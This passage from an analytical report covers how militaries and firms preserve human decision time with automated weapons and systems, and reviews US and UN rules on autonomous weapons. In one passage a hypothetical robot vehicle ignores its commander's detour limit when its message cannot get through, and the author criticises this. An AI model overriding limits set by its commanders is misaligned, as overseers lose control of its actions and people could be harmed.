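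Microsoft's case fits the explanation poorly because the defective fix dated from the summer, before the PHP alert. Microsoft didn't say what the fix was for. It said that neither AI nor AI agents caused the outage, but AI could still have found the flaw that prompted the fix.

Clayton told Congress that the outages were unrelated, while Representative James Walkinshaw said they were no coincidence because everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both could be right, since the outages may have shared no technical fault but still been more likely because so many organisations were installing so many patches.

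The government and the companies said there was no evidence that an attack had caused any of the outages. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, apparently in a separate incident. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but called the pace vital. He may well be right, but it is hard to check because nobody knows how many break-ins the patches prevented.

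## Ways to keep or regain time for judgement

A company can decide in advance which computers its software may disconnect during a break-in, so that people think the decision through when nobody is attacking. Armed forces do much the same with rules of engagement. They can also gain time by detecting threats earlier, making it less dangerous to wait, or agreeing with a rival to slow down.

### Deciding in advance

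Rules of engagement set out in advance what a crew may fire at, where and when. White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, describes a shift towards weapons that act by themselves once a prediction passes a set confidence score. The commander's main job may then be to set the conditions under which they act. White recommends that commanders require near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting.

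A pre-authorised response uses almost none of the decision window, but the judgement behind it may be hours old, as with an Aegis crew's doctrine statements. An authorisation that lapses after an hour limits how old that judgement can be, though somebody then has to renew it every hour.

Limits on area and time also reduce a drone's chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone searching for missile launchers by itself comes across one lorry per 100 square kilometres each hour that looks like a launcher, and attacks 5% of those lorries. If it searches 400 square kilometres for five hours, it comes across 20 such lorries and attacks one on average. If it searches 40 square kilometres for one hour, it attacks a lorry on one mission in 50. But a launcher driving at 20 mph from the middle of the smaller area would leave it in about seven minutes, so a tight limit works only if an officer already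 knows roughly where the target is.

A cap on the number of attacks a weapon can make before a person checks the results limits how often it can repeat an error. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), describes a hypothetical weapon that was trained to recognise soldiers with rifles but learned to look for people holding something long and thin, so it attacks civilians with umbrellas or crutches. It could make this mistake 20 times under a cap of 20 attacks, but only twice under a cap of two.

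Short-range guns such as Phalanx are the most encouraging example of deciding in advance when to fire, because few things that fly fast and low towards a warship are harmless. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 also fired under a rule made in advance. The rule was reasonable, but the system had misidentified the aircraft.

### Reversible steps first

A machine can immediately take any step its operators can undo, while a person considers the rest. Suppose a ship's crew need 10 seconds to prepare a weapon and 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. Done one after the other, these take 30 seconds, which left the ship in the earlier example with no shot at a missile flying at 900 metres per second. If the computer prepares the weapon while the captain spends the same 20 seconds deciding, the whole process takes 20 seconds and the ship gets one shot.

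Reversible steps are also worth taking on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less harm. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines on a false alarm and wasted some fuel. White wants automated systems to respond to uncertainty with defensive measures or a "silent standby", so that they default to restraint.

This method needs a firm barrier between preparing and firing. The officer who told the Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready thought this was only a preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one of them fired. A step that one side can reverse can also alarm the other, as Brezhnev's letter about the 1979 false alarm shows. A ship that points its weapons at another can turn them away, but the other captain may act before it does.

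Holding fire can also be irreversible, as it is when a crew faces a real missile. The safe default therefore depends on what is approaching and how sure the crew are.

### Forces that can wait

A force that can survive a first blow doesn't slow the attack down, but it makes waiting cheaper. Let q be the chance that an alarm is genuine, S the loss from waiting if it is, and W the loss from responding if it is false. Waiting is better as long as

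q < W / (W + S)

If losing the whole force would be half as bad as starting a war by mistake, a leader should wait unless the alarm is at least 67% likely to be genuine. If most of the force is safe at sea, and losing the rest would be only a twentieth as bad as a mistaken war, the threshold rises to 95%. These ratios are invented, but they show how hiding the force can substitute for several more sensors.

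Submarines are an expensive way to hide a nuclear force, and the evidence for their calming effect is indirect, since nobody has ever used nuclear weapons against a country that had its own. Companies can get a similar benefit more cheaply by keeping recent backups out of an intruder's reach. A company that can rebuild its network after a ransom attack has less reason to shut down an important server on a doubtful alert, although backups don't help against an intruder who came to steal the files.

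### Pauses and the stock market

Stock exchanges have tested deliberate pauses far more than armed forces have. In the flash crash of 2010, the market recovered after a five-second halt, which is good evidence for the "circuit-breakers" that White recommends.

Longer halts have a mixed record. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of those days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A pause seems to help most when selling triggers more selling, as it did in 2010. In 2020 investors were reacting to real bad news, which had not changed 15 minutes later. Nobody knows how the market would have behaved without the halts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

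A pause can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators withdrew the rule. Traders who expected a halt had reason to sell before trading stopped. Rival armed forces that know when a ceasefire will begin might likewise step up their attacks just before it.

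Unlike an exchange, which can halt trading for everyone, a navy can normally pause only its own actions. If its opponent is ready to fire, the pause gives the opponent time to do so. A one-sided pause makes more sense when the target can't move. American commanders would have lost very little by taking an extra day to check the building in Minab.

White also suggests random audits, in which staff have to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. The audits would give commanders a rough idea of the error rate and keep the staff in practice, though they wouldn't catch many errors directly. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, auditing 50 of them would find one on average.

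### Hotlines and advance notice

A hotline lets a side that has launched by mistake explain what happened. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, so the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the scene. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the Arab-Israeli war.

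Hotlines cost little, but they only help if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A call also takes minutes. If two navies each respond to a warning within one minute, both would have fired before an interpreter could join the call.

The caller may also be lying. Suppose a government that fired by mistake would always say so, and an attacker would claim a mistake nine times out of ten. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9, which hardly changes them. The call is more informative if the caller adds something the other side can check, such as where the missile will land or that no others will follow.

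Advance notice of a launch takes no time out of the decision window. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to include the planned launch and impact areas. A radar crew can then compare the notice with what they see. This only works if the notice reaches the crew. In 1995 Norway announced the launch of a research rocket a month ahead, but the Russian radar crew never heard about it.

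### From human control to human command

People who want to limit autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw four common elements from earlier definitions:

- Operators have enough training, and clear enough information, to make informed decisions.
- They have a way to intervene, and enough time to understand what is happening and decide.
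- The system is predictable and reliable, and its developers have tested it extensively.
- People remain accountable for it from design to retirement.

The second element concerns time directly but sets no minimum. A veto over a gun that fires within six seconds would hardly qualify, though the decision to switch the gun on might.

Hepworth and colleagues think constant oversight is too demanding, because it gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomy and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way many Western armies already treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to do the job. Human judgement therefore comes mostly before the action. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared such orders to the advance directives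 in which patients say what care they would want.

In an example story from Hepworth and colleagues, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway along. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative one would want from a good human subordinate.

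It probably is, for an ambulance. But the machine in the story also ignored a limit as soon as it became inconvenient. If a weapon treated the edge of its permitted area the same way, it could kill people before the commander heard about it, and an enemy could cause this by jamming the radio. An order to a weapon should therefore state which limits still apply when communication fails, and these should include limits on where and at whom it may fire. The story is invented, so it can't show how often a real machine would interpret its orders well.

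### The case nobody foresaw

Any advance decision can fail if the commander did not imagine the situation that arises. White accepts that models trained on past data cannot predict "Black Swan" events (rare ones that nobody planned for), and that a creative enemy could exploit this.

A confidence threshold can fail even in ordinary conditions if hostile aircraft are rarer than they were in testing. Suppose developers test a classifier in exercises where half of the aircraft are hostile, and its scores of 99% are right 99% of the time. In a tense week before any war, only one aircraft in 1,000 near the ship is hostile. By Bayes' rule, the same score then means a 9% chance that the aircraft is hostile. To be right 99% of the time, the captain would have to require a score of about 99.999%, and confirming that the classifier is that accurate would take a huge number of tests. Thresholds should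 rise in a murky crisis, as White argues, but they may have to rise much further than a commander would guess.

Stanislav Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, which supports the objection because his warning system could not have had that doubt. But people also misjudge unexpected situations, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they became more certain of a mistake over several minutes.

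The objection matters more when there is more time. When a missile will arrive in 33 seconds, a person has little chance to notice that the situation is unusual, so a rule made calmly beforehand is probably better. With ten minutes, somebody might well notice, and a rule that fires automatically removes that chance. White recommends that commanders have specialist teams try to fool their own systems before an enemy does. These tests would find some of the cases missing from the rules, but only those the teams can think of.

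### What national rules require

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. It sets no minimum time for a person to think. It exempts some supervised weapons from its special senior-level review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that come too fast or in large numbers.

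In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and fall back on manual control. The bill would not guarantee them enough time to use these controls. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and President Trump ordered the armed forces that month to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

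The bill was still a draft in October, when Horowitz and Kahn criticised its "micro-level regulation" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets and using a weapon against them. Software that recommends targets, such as Maven, belongs to the second stage and is not a weapon. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons would therefore not have required anyone to look longer at the school in Minab.

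Other governments' policies are no more exact about time. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. China supported a ban in 2018, but only on weapons that met criteria Hepworth and colleagues call implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so any weapon with an off switch would have been exempt.

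### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an expert group's draft from December, came fairly close to a rule about time. States were to limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and to ensure either that people could deactivate it "in a timely manner" or that it could destroy or disable itself. Because self-destruction or self-disabling was enough, even this draft did not require that a person be able to stop the weapon.

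The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 is weaker. Hankyoreh 21 found that it no longer includes the cap on the number of attacks, the ban on changing a weapon's targets or mission without human approval, or the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel argued against the last ban, saying that the law requires a reasonable assessment of harm, not foreknowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria replied that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection.

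Delegates also argued about word order. The draft called for "human judgement and control", but the final text refers to "control and human judgment". Supporters of the old wording feared that the new wording would let a machine exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that neither term requires constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

The report's definition may be broader than intended. It covers any combination of weapons and technology *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could include sensors and analysis software that might supply data to such a weapon. If so, states might have to review some of that software as part of a weapon, though a legal review before deployment doesn't give people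 more time to decide in battle.

Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Members of the existing treaty, who need consensus, met in November to decide whether to start negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. on the last day. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

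| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires about time or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force | Attacks stay within the intended time and area; no minimum time to decide |
| US Senate draft | Not law | A way to intervene or stop the system; no minimum time |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Replaced | Timely deactivation or self-destruction; limits on duration and number of attacks |
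| UN experts' report, September 2026 | Not binding | "Control and human judgment"; no cap on attacks |
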